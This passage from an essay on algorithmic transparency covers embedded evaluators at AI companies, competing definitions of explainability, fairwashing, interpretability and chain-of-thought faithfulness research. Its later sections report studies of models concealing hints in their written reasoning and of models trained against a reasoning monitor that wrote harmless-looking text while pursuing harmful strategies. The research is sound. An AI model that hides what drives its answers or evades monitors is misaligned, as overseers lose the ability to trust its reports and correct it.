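Public bodies do not always have the expertise either. Busuioc and colleagues cite the Netherlands Court of Auditors, which found that ministries that had outsourced their algorithms knew little about them and referred questions to the supplier. The article recommends that public authorities use their buying power. They could refuse to buy high-risk systems unless the supplier gives up its claims to secrecy, or they could build their own. It also recommends models simple enough for people to read directly,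 which it says perform as well as opaque ones in many, but not all, public tasks.

A harder objection is that some secrets protect people. The training data for benefit software consists of claimants' records, and publishing it would expose the people whom transparency is supposed to help. Ananny and Crawford add that openness can let the powerful intimidate vulnerable groups. The computer scientist Joshua Kroll and co-authors, quoted by Busuioc and colleagues, warn that disclosure could also help tax cheats or terrorists game the systems that select people for audits and security checks.

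Busuioc and colleagues answer the point about gaming with an argument from another computer scientist, Cynthia Rudin. In a well-designed system, people who try to improve their score do what the system wants. Someone who pays off an overdraft to raise their credit rating, for example, becomes a better credit risk. People also cannot change some of the facts a system uses, such as their past record. The systems most open to gaming rely on poor proxies that arguably nobody should use, such as water use as a sign of benefit fraud.

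This answer works well for credit scores but less well for fraud detection. A fraudster who knows which claims trigger an inspection can avoid the trigger and continue the fraud, even if the indicator is a good one. Keeping some selection rules from the public therefore seems justified. This argument does not justify keeping them from a court or an auditor, but providers often use it to claim that wider secrecy.

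### Evaluators inside AI companies

If the public cannot see everything and the company should not write its own report, an obvious compromise is to let independent experts inspect the company and publish their findings. Two large AI developers began allowing this in late 2026.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, would have access similar to that of Anthropic's own employees. The company says that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, but that outsiders with deep access can share evidence and reasoned conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic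 can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto publication.

In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, 2026).

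In both cases, then, the outsiders may inspect and publish, and the company may redact. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, showed how much the power to redact matters. It examined how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. For this report, Anthropic could redact any information that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers.

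METR could state its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. These disclosures are a safeguard, similar to the one in California's SB 53, because readers at least know where the gaps are. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and other experts who might have read it differently cannot examine it.

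In *Reclaiming transparency*'s terms, METR's staff get something close to disclosure, while everyone else gets communication. The public version is better than usual because an outsider wrote it and the company could only make cuts. The AI Act's arrangement is nearly the reverse. A European market surveillance authority can compel a provider to hand over documents but must keep most of what it learns confidential, whereas METR can publish but sees only what Anthropic agrees to show it.

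This dependence on consent is a central complaint of *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026), a newsletter essay from September. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. SE Gyges replies that a bank supervisor has legal authority, whereas Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. The essay also argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to the industry. It quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them.

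The essay predates the October terms, but those terms do not remove the problem of consent, because a company that invites its evaluators can also turn others away. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing.

METR's earlier work is somewhat relevant to the charge that it is too close to the industry. In May 2026 METR (2026) published a review of the section of Anthropic's February risk report on the danger of AI automating research. It also published an updated review that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the report, and kept the original available. An appendix explains how METR did the review and how the two versions differ. Readers can compare the versions, which makes undue influence easier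 to spot, but this does not show what METR would do if it found something that threatened a major product release.

Access also does not guarantee a sound assessment. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too. Hugging Face is in early talks with Anthropic about evaluation work. Tests are especially hard to repeat when most of a report's key evidence is missing.

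In late November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked to see that evidence in the unredacted METR report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused in a letter on 4 December, citing commercial sensitivity and the risk of accelerating other developers. White accepts that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify and calls this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

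Byrne (2026) replied the same day. He accepted that there is a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that this does not justify withholding it from a parliamentary committee that would treat it as confidential. He asked for a copy on those terms by 11 December. If Anthropic agrees, elected politicians will be able to check METR's reasoning against the evidence but, like the European authorities, will be unable to tell the public much of what they saw.

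## Explainability, interpretability and explicability

People with full access to a system often still need an explanation they can follow. Explainability usually means that someone can give such an explanation of how or why the system produced a result. Interpretability usually means that people can understand the model directly, without a separate explanation. Explicability, a mostly European term, also covers who is accountable for the result. Official documents and researchers often use these terms differently, so a buyer learns little from a supplier's promise that its model is "interpretable" until the supplier defines the word.

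### Explicability as a principle

In the EU expert group's guidelines, explicability is one of four ethical principles, alongside respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm and fairness, while explainability is a more specific part of the transparency requirement. *Explainability in AI Policies* (Nannini, Balayn and Smith, 2023), a review of EU, US and UK documents, breaks explicability down into what a system can do, what purpose it serves, and how and why it reaches its outputs. The guidelines ask for more explicability where the consequences are more serious. They also allow other measures, such as audits and good records, to take the place of an explanation when a particular output cannot be explained. A supplier could therefore satisfy the principle of explicability with a system that is not very explainable.

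Floridi and Cowls (2019), in *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*, define explicability more precisely, as a combination of intelligibility and accountability. Intelligibility answers the question "how does it work?", both for experts such as engineers and for non-experts such as patients. Accountability answers "who is responsible for the way it works?" The paper compares six prominent sets of AI principles, 47 principles in all, with the four principles of medical ethics: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting autonomy and acting justly. These four covered much of the material, but not the repeated demand that people should be able to understand AI and hold someone to account for it. Floridi and Cowls therefore added explicability as a fifth principle.

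They argue that the other four principles depend on this one. Nobody can tell whether a system does good or harm without understanding its effects. People cannot make an informed choice to delegate a decision without knowing how the AI would act in their place, and justice requires knowing whom to hold responsible when something goes wrong.

Under this definition, a bank clearly fails if it names a manager responsible for a scoring model that nobody understands, or if it publishes a simple formula without anyone willing to defend it. But the principle does not specify how accurate an explanation must be or who has to provide it.

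### What happened, how and why

NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the US agency's risk framework, separates the terms differently, by the question each can answer. Transparency can answer "what happened" in a system, explainability "how" the system reached a decision, and interpretability "why" it did so and what the result means to the user.

In most machine learning research, by contrast, interpretability is a property of the model itself. Mittelstadt's *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* uses "interpretability" for both how a model works and what causes a particular output, and uses "transparency" only for how people design, test and govern the system. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats explainability and interpretability as synonyms.

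| Source | Explainability | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| NIST | A representation of the mechanisms by which a system operates | The meaning of its output, given what the system is for |
| Nannini and colleagues | The ability to communicate useful information about a complex system's inner workings | People's ability to understand those workings themselves |
| Mittelstadt | No separate definition | The capacity to understand how a model works and what its outputs mean, and to explain this in human terms |
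| Barez and colleagues | The feasibility of getting explanations that match what the model did | The same |

These differences could matter in a contract. If a city asks for an "interpretable" benefit model, a supplier could comply in NIST's sense by adding a clear note on what each score means, even if the model remained too complicated for anyone to follow. Nannini and colleagues found that AI standards writers had no consensus on the meaning of "explainability" or "interpretability", and that policies often rely on coarse notions of what an explanation is.

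An earlier NIST report is more precise about what makes an explanation good. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, propose that

- an explainable system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes ("explanation");
- the intended audience can understand them ("meaningful");
- they correctly reflect how the system produced the output ("explanation accuracy");
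- the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output ("knowledge limits").

A clear, convincing explanation can satisfy the first two principles even if it is false, because only the third requires it to be true. Whether the explanation is true is also separate from whether the decision is correct, since a system can reach the right answer and give a false account of how it got there, or the reverse. A program for identifying birds follows the fourth principle if it receives a photo of an apple and reports that it cannot find a bird.

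Phillips and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have standard measures for the accuracy of decisions but are still developing them for the accuracy of explanations. This gap is serious because a buyer can easily check that an explanation exists and ask users whether they understand it, but may have no good way to check whether it is accurate.

### The trouble with "interpretable"

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, examined how machine learning researchers used the word and concluded that it had no agreed meaning. Papers called models interpretable without defining the term, or used it for quite different properties. Lipton separates three ways in which a model itself can be transparent:

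- Simulatability: a person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time.
- Decomposability: each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning.
- Algorithmic transparency: people understand how the training method behaves, for example because they can prove that it will settle on a single solution.

Post-hoc explanations provide information about a trained model, often without revealing how it works. They include written reasons, images with the important parts highlighted, and examples of similar cases.

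A model can have one of these properties and lack another. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, but nobody can work through one with thousands of inputs by hand. A compact neural network might be easier to follow, even though researchers often describe linear models as interpretable and neural networks as opaque. A linear model's weights can also mislead. In a model of flu risk, vaccination might appear to raise or lower the risk depending on whether the model also includes age and immune problems.

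Lipton also argues that people want interpretability because test scores can fail to measure what they care about. One model, trained to predict deaths from pneumonia, rated patients with asthma as lower risk. This was accurate for the hospital's records because doctors had treated those patients more aggressively. But if a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, patients with asthma would have received less of the treatment that had kept them alive. Testing the model on similar records would not reveal this problem, but a person who could read the model might notice it.

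Lipton advises stating which kind of interpretability a model has and showing evidence for it. The conflicting definitions above suggest that this advice is still sound ten years later.

### One refusal, several explanations

Even a model that is interpretable in all of Lipton's senses allows more than one explanation of the same decision. Suppose a bank calculates

score = 3 × income − 2 × debts

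with both amounts in units of €10,000, and approves anyone who scores at least 6. An applicant with an income of €30,000 and debts of €20,000 scores 9 − 4 = 5, so the bank refuses her.

One common type of explanation measures how much each factor contributed to the result. To do this for an applicant, a bank has to compare her with someone else. It multiplies the difference between them on each factor by that factor's weight.

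| Compared with | Their score | Contribution of her income | Contribution of her debts |
|---|---|---|---|
| An average applicant (income €40,000, debts €10,000) | 10 | −3 | −2 |
| A barely approved applicant (income €30,000, debts €15,000) | 6 | 0 | −1 |

Her income is the main reason for the refusal in the first comparison and not a reason at all in the second. Both calculations are exact, and the formula gives no grounds for preferring either. The average applicant is a natural choice for describing how she differs from other customers, while the barely approved one better shows what kept her from getting a loan. If the bank gives her only one of these explanations without naming the comparison, she may draw the wrong conclusion about what to change.

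A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different result, so the bank doesn't have to choose a comparison. The applicant was one point short, so about €3,333 more income or €5,000 less debt would have been enough, as would a combination such as €1,000 more income and €3,500 less debt. The bank still has to decide which of these changes to mention, ideally one she can achieve.

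None of these explanations shows why the threshold is 6. At 5, the bank would have approved her. Someone at the bank chose the figure, perhaps to limit losses or because the bank had limited funds to lend, but the formula does not include the reason. In Floridi and Cowls's terms, the model is intelligible, but accountability requires a person who can defend the threshold. Explanation methods cannot be used to settle whether the bank owes her that defence, because that is a legal and moral question.

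### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Cynthia Rudin thinks that organisations making high-stakes decisions should use models that people can read, like the loan formula, instead of trying to explain models that people cannot read. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) defines an interpretable model as one whose form is constrained so that it is useful to someone or is consistent with what people know about the subject. For example, a designer might limit the number of inputs or ensure that a higher income can never lower a credit score. Rudin holds that no single definition can cover every field.

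Rudin criticises the technical use of "explanation" to mean a second model that imitates the first. Such a model cannot be perfectly faithful, because a perfect copy would make the original unnecessary. If it agrees with the original 90% of the time, it is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and a person who receives an explanation cannot tell whether theirs is one of them.

The second model might also match the results while using different factors. Rudin makes this criticism of ProPublica's analysis of the COMPAS reoffending tool. The journalists fitted a linear model to its scores, found that their model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, and COMPAS does not appear to be linear, so the tool might not use race at all. (This does not settle whether its errors fall more heavily on Black defendants.) Rudin would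 call models like the journalists' "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. Mittelstadt also finds it confusing to call them explanations, and treats them as tools people can use to derive explanatory statements.

Rudin argues that the usual defence of black boxes, that they are more accurate, is a myth, at least for structured data with meaningful features, such as age or number of past offences. On a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Interpreting the results helped the team much more, because it exposed problems in the data that they could correct. In criminal justice, a model with three rules, based only on age and past crimes, was as accurate as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 factors. Using so many factors also makes mistakes more likely. If staff mistype 1% of the entries, more than half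 of all COMPAS forms will contain at least one error.

*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates Rudin's proposed rule that nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects lives unless the deployer can prove that no interpretable model is similarly accurate. The rule is attractive mainly because it places the burden of proof on a particular organisation and defines failure clearly. It would probably rule out most black boxes for scoring loans or benefit claims.

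The rule is less useful for systems that have no interpretable alternative. Rudin argues that designers can build some interpretability into image recognition without losing accuracy, but language models are harder to replace with interpretable ones. Barez and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers trained language models with far fewer internal connections. These models were easier to analyse but performed worse, and one that matched an ordinary model would have to be impractically large. In its framework, NIST also recognises a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability in some cases. Lipton warns that insisting on transparency to win doctors' trust could delay tools that would improve health care. Rudin accepts that some high-stakes decision might require a black box, but had not encountered one when she wrote her paper.

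### Fairwashing and honest disagreement

An organisation that writes its own explanations can also mislead people deliberately. Researchers call this "fairwashing" when the explanation makes an unfair system look fair.

Suppose the bank secretly subtracts one point from the score of everyone who lives in a certain district and gives its regulator the original formula as an explanation. The formula then gives the wrong result only for residents who score at least 6 but less than 7 before the deduction. If a tenth of applicants live in the district and a tenth of those score in that range, the formula matches 99% of the bank's decisions. The remaining 1% are exactly the people the bank refused because of where they live, so a high average match can hide the discrimination.

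The bank can also give each of these people a plausible reason. A resident with an income of €35,000 and debts of €20,000 scores 6.5 before the deduction and 5.5 after it. Compared with the average applicant, her income lowers her score by 1.5 points and her debts lower it by 2. The bank can truthfully tell her that both counted against her, without mentioning the district.

Some methods explain a decision by feeding the model slightly altered versions of the case and fitting a simple formula to the results. Software that could recognise these artificial cases might apply the secret deduction only to real applicants, and an auditor using such a method would find nothing wrong. Comparing the bank's real decisions inside and outside the district would be a better test, but it requires access to the bank's records.

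Lipton points out that developers who train a system to give satisfying explanations may unintentionally produce plausible but misleading ones, and that people do much the same. Universities, for instance, have attributed admissions decisions to qualities such as "leadership" when the real reasons were often racial or gender discrimination.

Honest explanations can also disagree, as the two comparisons for the loan did. The problem is worse for image recognition, where a common method produces a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most affect the result. According to Lipton, changing a single pixel can produce a very different map. Rudin has the opposite complaint, that maps can be too similar. In one example, the map for why a photo might show a Siberian husky looks essentially the same as the map for why it might show a flute, because the maps show which part of the photo matters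 but not what the network does with it.

If several methods give different explanations and a law requires only "an explanation", the provider can pick the most flattering one. Nannini and colleagues warn that vague wording gives providers this discretion and makes ethics washing easier. A more careful rule would specify the method and the comparison, and require the provider to report how often the explanation fails and for whom.

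### Reverse-engineering a network

AI safety researchers often use "interpretability" for a more ambitious project. The Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI safety, describes mechanistic interpretability as the attempt to understand how neural networks perform their tasks, for example by finding the circuits inside them. It contrasts this with methods that trace an output back to part of an input, such as the pixels that led a model to label an image "horse".

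Researchers look for patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to a concept or a step in a calculation. They then suppress or replace a pattern and observe whether the output changes. This is better evidence than a correlation because it tests whether the pattern helped cause the output.

Barez and colleagues describe a study by Lindsey and colleagues that used this approach to find out how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, adds 36 and 59. Some of the model's internal features worked like a lookup table for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, while others calculated the sum. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached its answer, it described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one. The answer was correct, but the explanation left out the lookup table.

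This kind of research is the most direct way to check what Phillips and colleagues call explanation accuracy, but it is difficult. A language model spreads its calculations across many components and can often reach the same answer by several routes, so blocking one part may leave the answer unchanged even if the model normally uses that part. An intervention can also change more than researchers intended. The most detailed methods are hard to apply to large models, and less demanding ones mostly find correlations. Even a complete map of the circuits would be useful mainly to specialists, who would still have to explain it to a loan applicant.

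### Whether written reasoning is faithful

Most people who use a language model get a much simpler account of how it works. Many models write out intermediate steps before answering, which researchers call a chain of thought. These steps often improve the answer, and they look like an explanation.

Barez and colleagues set four conditions for such reasoning to be faithful, meaning that it correctly describes what produced the answer:

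- Causal relevance: each step matters, so replacing one with its opposite would affect the answer.
- Causal dependence: the answer results from the written steps, and not from some other factor that they disguise.
- Completeness: the text includes every critical cause of the answer.
- Soundness: the steps meet the appropriate standards of good reasoning, such as logic or legal rules.

The last condition, soundness, is a poor fit because a model that accurately reported its bad reasoning would fail it, even though the report would be faithful. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that soundness is not strictly required, but they still list all four conditions as jointly necessary. The other three are more useful, and researchers can test them.

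In the most common test, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that a particular answer is right. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of such cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a much larger version on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. The models included DeepSeek-R1 and several from late 2025 and early 2026. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six kinds of hint, all pointing to a wrong answer, for a total of 41,832 runs. The five kinds of hint that added text to the question changed the answer to the suggested one in 10,276 cases, and the models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning in 69.7% of those cases. This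 rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not reliably more faithful.

The kind of hint and the method of marking both made a large difference. Young used Claude Sonnet 4 as the main judge of whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. A second procedure searched for key phrases and sent unclear cases to a panel of three other models.

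| Content of the hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the second procedure |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

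The two columns differ most for the professor. One likely reason is that the phrase search counted any mention of an expert's opinion, while the judge looked for signs that the answer depended on it. A model can mention the professor only as a check on its own conclusion, without disclosing that the professor's opinion changed its answer.

These results do not show that models have become more faithful since 2025. Young measured 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, almost twice the earlier figure, but attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. The 25% figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is also poor evidence about the leading closed models of late 2026, which are several generations newer. Unfaithful reasoning seems to be common, at a rate that varies widely with the model, the hint and the test.

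Users may see even less than these figures suggest, because many products show only the final answer or a short version of the reasoning. A rougher keyword search found some acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. The contrast was starkest for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, at 93% and 0%. Young interprets the gap as systematic suppression, which may be too strong, since a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. Either way, a person who reads only the answer would usually not learn about the hint.

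Researchers nonetheless often rely on written reasoning as an explanation. Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 papers about chain of thought, dating from April 2024 to June 2025, and used a language model to classify their claims. Of these papers, 21.7% built a method or safety argument that would fail if the reasoning were unfaithful. Among the 35 papers on medical AI, 14 did so. The sample is small, but the result is worrying because a doctor who reads a convincing chain of reasoning about a scan may not suspect that the diagnosis depended on something else.

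### What a partial explanation is good for

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that hint tests make written reasoning look worse than it is, because the tests treat incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A model's calculations are spread across many components, so any short written account must leave something out, and that may include the hint. Their paper, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, replies to an earlier version of the paper by Barez and colleagues.

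The researchers first repeated the usual test on three small models and found, as others had, that the reasoning left out the hint in at least 80% of cases. They then applied two other tests to these cases. In the first, they replaced the reasoning with three dots and checked whether the answer changed. It changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% in one setting, which suggests that the reasoning had affected the answer. In the second, they made the model unlearn individual steps of the reasoning. For one of the models, at least half of the texts they could test this way contained a step that mattered. The tests also ranked the models differently, so how faithful a model appears depends partly on the test used.

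Zaman and Srivastava also had each model answer the same question many times. When the hint came from a professor, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts would mention it rose to almost 90% for one model, but stayed below 50% for the other two. When hints were hidden in data tags or visual markers, extra attempts made little difference.

This is good evidence that an explanation can omit the hint without being entirely fictional, but weaker evidence that people can rely on it. The unlearning test is lenient, because it counts a whole chain as faithful if a single step matters. Someone who asks a question once also gets one explanation, not the best of 16. In the current version of their paper, Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate the problem, but maintain that any notable degree of unfaithfulness is dangerous.

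The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Neither thinks that all written reasoning is faithful, or that it has to describe every internal calculation. Barez and colleagues judge written reasoning partly by whether people can still use it. If a model uses a memorised shortcut, for example to add 36 and 59, and leaves it out of its reasoning, they consider the account incomplete but not false, and useful if someone checks it. If a model corrects a mistake in its working without saying so, the answer is right but the written steps may be wrong. They call reasoning "actively misleading" only when the model invents a justification for an answer it took from a hint.

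Monitoring a model for misconduct may not require a complete explanation. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. That record would be terrible for an explanation but could be quite good for detecting misconduct. Monitoring can stop working, however, if developers train a model to pass it. Barez and colleagues describe experiments by Baker and colleagues in which models rewarded for passing a check on their reasoning learned to write harmless-looking text while still carrying out harmful strategies.

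The explanation the loan applicant needs also depends on her purpose. "Owe €5,000 less" is incomplete but sufficient if she wants to reapply, and nearly useless if she suspects that the bank discriminates against her district. The formula that the bank gave its regulator would be more useful to the resident with the hidden deduction. She could calculate her score of 6.5, see that it was above the threshold, and ask why the bank had refused her.

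## To whom an explanation is owed, and why

Several people might want an explanation of the same loan model. An engineer may need to find the fault behind a strange score, and a loan officer has to decide whether to rely on that score. The refused applicant may want to challenge the decision or do better next time, and citizens may ask why banks are allowed to use such a model. Nannini and colleagues note that people with different purposes value different kinds of explanation.

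| Purpose | Who needs the explanation | What it should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging | Engineers | The inputs and internal steps behind a wrong result |
| Trust | People who use the system or are subject to it | Enough about how a result arose to tell when to doubt it |
| Contesting a decision | The affected person | The data and rule behind the decision, and the reasons for that rule |
| Planning one's life | Anyone who may apply later | What people can do to get a better result |
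| Public justification | Citizens and their representatives | Why anyone may apply this rule to everyone, and who chose it |

An explanation may serve one of these purposes but fail at another, as the advice to owe €5,000 less does. Trust is a risky goal, because a fluent explanation can make people trust a bad system. In *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, Cheon (2025) therefore asks for explanations that give affected people *warranted* trust, and argues that decision-makers also need explanations for the sake of their own autonomy. Some other philosophers think only one of these groups is owed an explanation, and others think neither is.

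### The interest in speaking for oneself

In 2009 Washington, D.C., set out to improve its schools and introduced a model to identify poorly performing teachers. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to explain why. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, uses this case to introduce an argument that people in their position have a moral right to an explanation. It has five steps:

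1. People have a right to constrain decision-makers if the constraint protects a weighty, widespread interest from a real threat, does so better than the alternatives, and has a cost that everyone could reasonably accept.
2. People have such an interest in "informed self-advocacy", meaning the ability to influence the rules they live under, plan around them, and hold someone to account for mistakes.
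3. Opaque rules threaten this interest.
4. Explanations protect it better than other kinds of information.
5. Decision-makers can provide them at a tolerable cost.

The second step applies only to institutions that have authority over people who cannot reasonably avoid them, such as courts and welfare offices. The third applies to paper bureaucracies as well as software. Vredenburgh's first example is Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, who never learns what he is accused of.

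People who want to influence or contest a rule need to know the rule and the main reasons for it. People who want to plan need to know what generally causes the outcome that the rule rewards. A loan applicant, for example, needs to know what tends to help people repay, rather than which change in the inputs would have altered one model's score. Acting on that knowledge makes the applicant more likely to repay, instead of only improving their score.

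One objection to the fourth step is that evidence of wrongdoing is easier to provide than an explanation and works just as well. Kyle Behm, an American who had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder, applied for a series of low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade, on a personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, used this information to file a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh replies that most people in Behm's position have no lawyer in the family and would not have known that the test could be challenged. On her account, they would have needed the employer's reasons for thinking that the test measured something relevant to the job.

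The burden of providing explanations is harder to deal with. A simple explanation may leave out what the person needs, while a detailed one may be usable only by experts. Tailoring explanations to each person would solve this but burden decision-makers too much. Vredenburgh proposes that decision-makers give a high-level description of the rules, and that people have free access to experts who can help them use it. Caseworkers in Indiana provided this kind of help until the state automated its welfare system. Claimants then received notices saying "failure to cooperate" and had nobody to ask which form or signature was missing.

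This answer is weakest for complex models. Vredenburgh suggests describing them with a simpler model that imitates their results, but Rudin objects to this because the imitation is sometimes wrong. Vredenburgh accepts that some systems may be impossible to describe accurately in simple terms, and would rule out opaque ones where the stakes are high and the system distributes harms or entitlements. Under this rule, a city could not use such a system to decide on housing benefit if claimants could not learn what its rules required. For competitive benefits such as jobs, a rougher explanation may be enough, since fairness mainly requires that applicants understand the rules about equally well.

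*No right to an explanation* (Karlan and Kugelberg, 2025) rejects the conclusion for most cases and most kinds of explanation, including explanations of particular bureaucratic decisions. The fourth step does seem vulnerable, because if any refused claimant could have an independent official decide her case again, the official might correct the mistake without anyone explaining it. But she would still have to guess whether an appeal was worth her time, and a new decision would not help her plan. Vredenburgh treats explanations and appeals as one package, because neither is much use without the other.

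### Explaining the decision or the machine

In *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, Robbins (2019) argues that the principle of explicability attaches the duty to explain to the decision maker, when it should attach to the decision. He expects an explanation when his daughter hits her brother, because hitting causes harm, but not when she suddenly starts to dance. It would be odd to conclude from this that all children must be explicable. Similarly, refusing a loan requires an explanation whether a person or a machine makes the decision, while a move in the board game Go does not.

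A blanket requirement could therefore keep useful systems out of service. One of Robbins's examples is software that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It detected 93% of cases, compared with 73% for human operators, and was 30 seconds faster on average. Robbins thinks people should judge it on its accuracy. He also says it cannot cause harm, which is too strong, since operators might learn to assume nothing is wrong when it gives no alert. He acknowledges this concern in a footnote.

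Robbins differs from Vredenburgh on who should receive the explanation. He thinks the principle exists to keep decisions under meaningful human control, so the explanation should go to the person who can accept, challenge or overrule the decision, namely the loan officer or doctor who uses the system. A loan applicant who learns that her debt-to-income ratio counted against her usually cannot tell whether it was high enough to justify a refusal. Robbins allows that affected people may need explanations for other purposes, such as contesting an incorrect decision. This is a large concession, because contesting decisions is one of the main reasons people demand explanations.

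The "catch" in the title of the 2019 paper is a dilemma. A person can check an explanation only if she already knows which considerations are acceptable. If she does, programmers can write them into ordinary software, and nobody needs machine learning. If she does not, the explanation does not help her judge the decision.

The dilemma is weaker than it looks, because people can know which factors are acceptable without knowing how much each should count. A bank may be sure that income and debts are relevant and that an applicant's district is not, but still need data to learn that income should have a weight of 3 and debts a weight of 2. It could then use an explanation to check that the district played no part. The dilemma is more of a problem for models that find patterns nobody can put into words.

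Robbins (2025), in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, argues that the ethical value of an explanation depends on whether anyone can check the output independently. A doctor can check a suspected skin cancer with a biopsy, so an explanation adds nothing of ethical value. Nobody can check in this way whether a hiring system chose the best candidate, because even if she does well, another applicant might have done better. People therefore have to judge the reasons for the choice. But a post-hoc explanation only estimates those reasons, much as a second committee might guess at a hiring committee's reasons without speaking to its members.

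Robbins concludes that post-hoc explanations can suggest hypotheses to researchers but have no ethical value, and that organisations should avoid black boxes where they need interpretability. In *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, Babic and Cohen similarly argue that current methods often do not meet the conditions that would make explainability a moral or legal requirement.

In the biopsy example, however, doctors test the moles that the software flags and may never test one that it wrongly calls harmless. Those errors can go unnoticed even though a biopsy could in principle reveal them. The claim that post-hoc explanations have *no* ethical value also goes further than the evidence. An estimate that a hiring model relies heavily on applicants' addresses could give an auditor good reason to investigate, even if an estimate showing no such reliance proved nothing.

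### Whether machines face a double standard

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), John Zerilli and colleagues argue that critics of opaque AI expect more of machines than of people. When a caseworker explains a refusal, she gives reasons and does not describe what happened in her brain. Her account may leave out a prejudice she is unaware of, or justify a conclusion she had already reached. Zerilli and colleagues argue that if society accepts such explanations from officials, it should not demand a full account of a machine's inner workings.

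The comparison is a fair argument against demanding every technical detail, but it does not justify leaving a machine's decisions entirely unexplained. A caseworker's supervisor can question her, compare her answers with the file and ask how she would treat a similar case. A fault in the city's software also affects every claimant, not just those assigned to one prejudiced caseworker. Vredenburgh thinks the standard for algorithms should be at least as strict as for people, partly because explaining algorithms takes fewer resources. The claim about resources looks optimistic, given how often explanation methods disagree or mislead.

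Maya Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020) treats interpretability as a poor proxy for other goals, which people could pursue directly. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, summarises the main arguments:

- A decision-maker can be justified in believing a system's output if the system is reliable enough.
- Auditors can detect discrimination by comparing results across groups, and developers can correct it, without knowing how the model works.
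- When a person and a system disagree, it may be enough to know which features the system considered.

Buijsman answers that an accurate system does not guarantee accurate decisions, because people often ignore good advice or follow bad advice. They need some basis for telling the two apart. Correcting mistakes also takes more than an output and an accuracy score. An applicant may accept every fact the bank used and still want to dispute its reasoning from those facts, but to do so she has to know what that reasoning was.

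Krishnan's argument is stronger on discrimination. Comparing results across groups is often a better test for it than reading explanations, as the example of the bank's secret deduction for one district suggests. But a resident cannot learn from a group average whether the deduction changed her own result.

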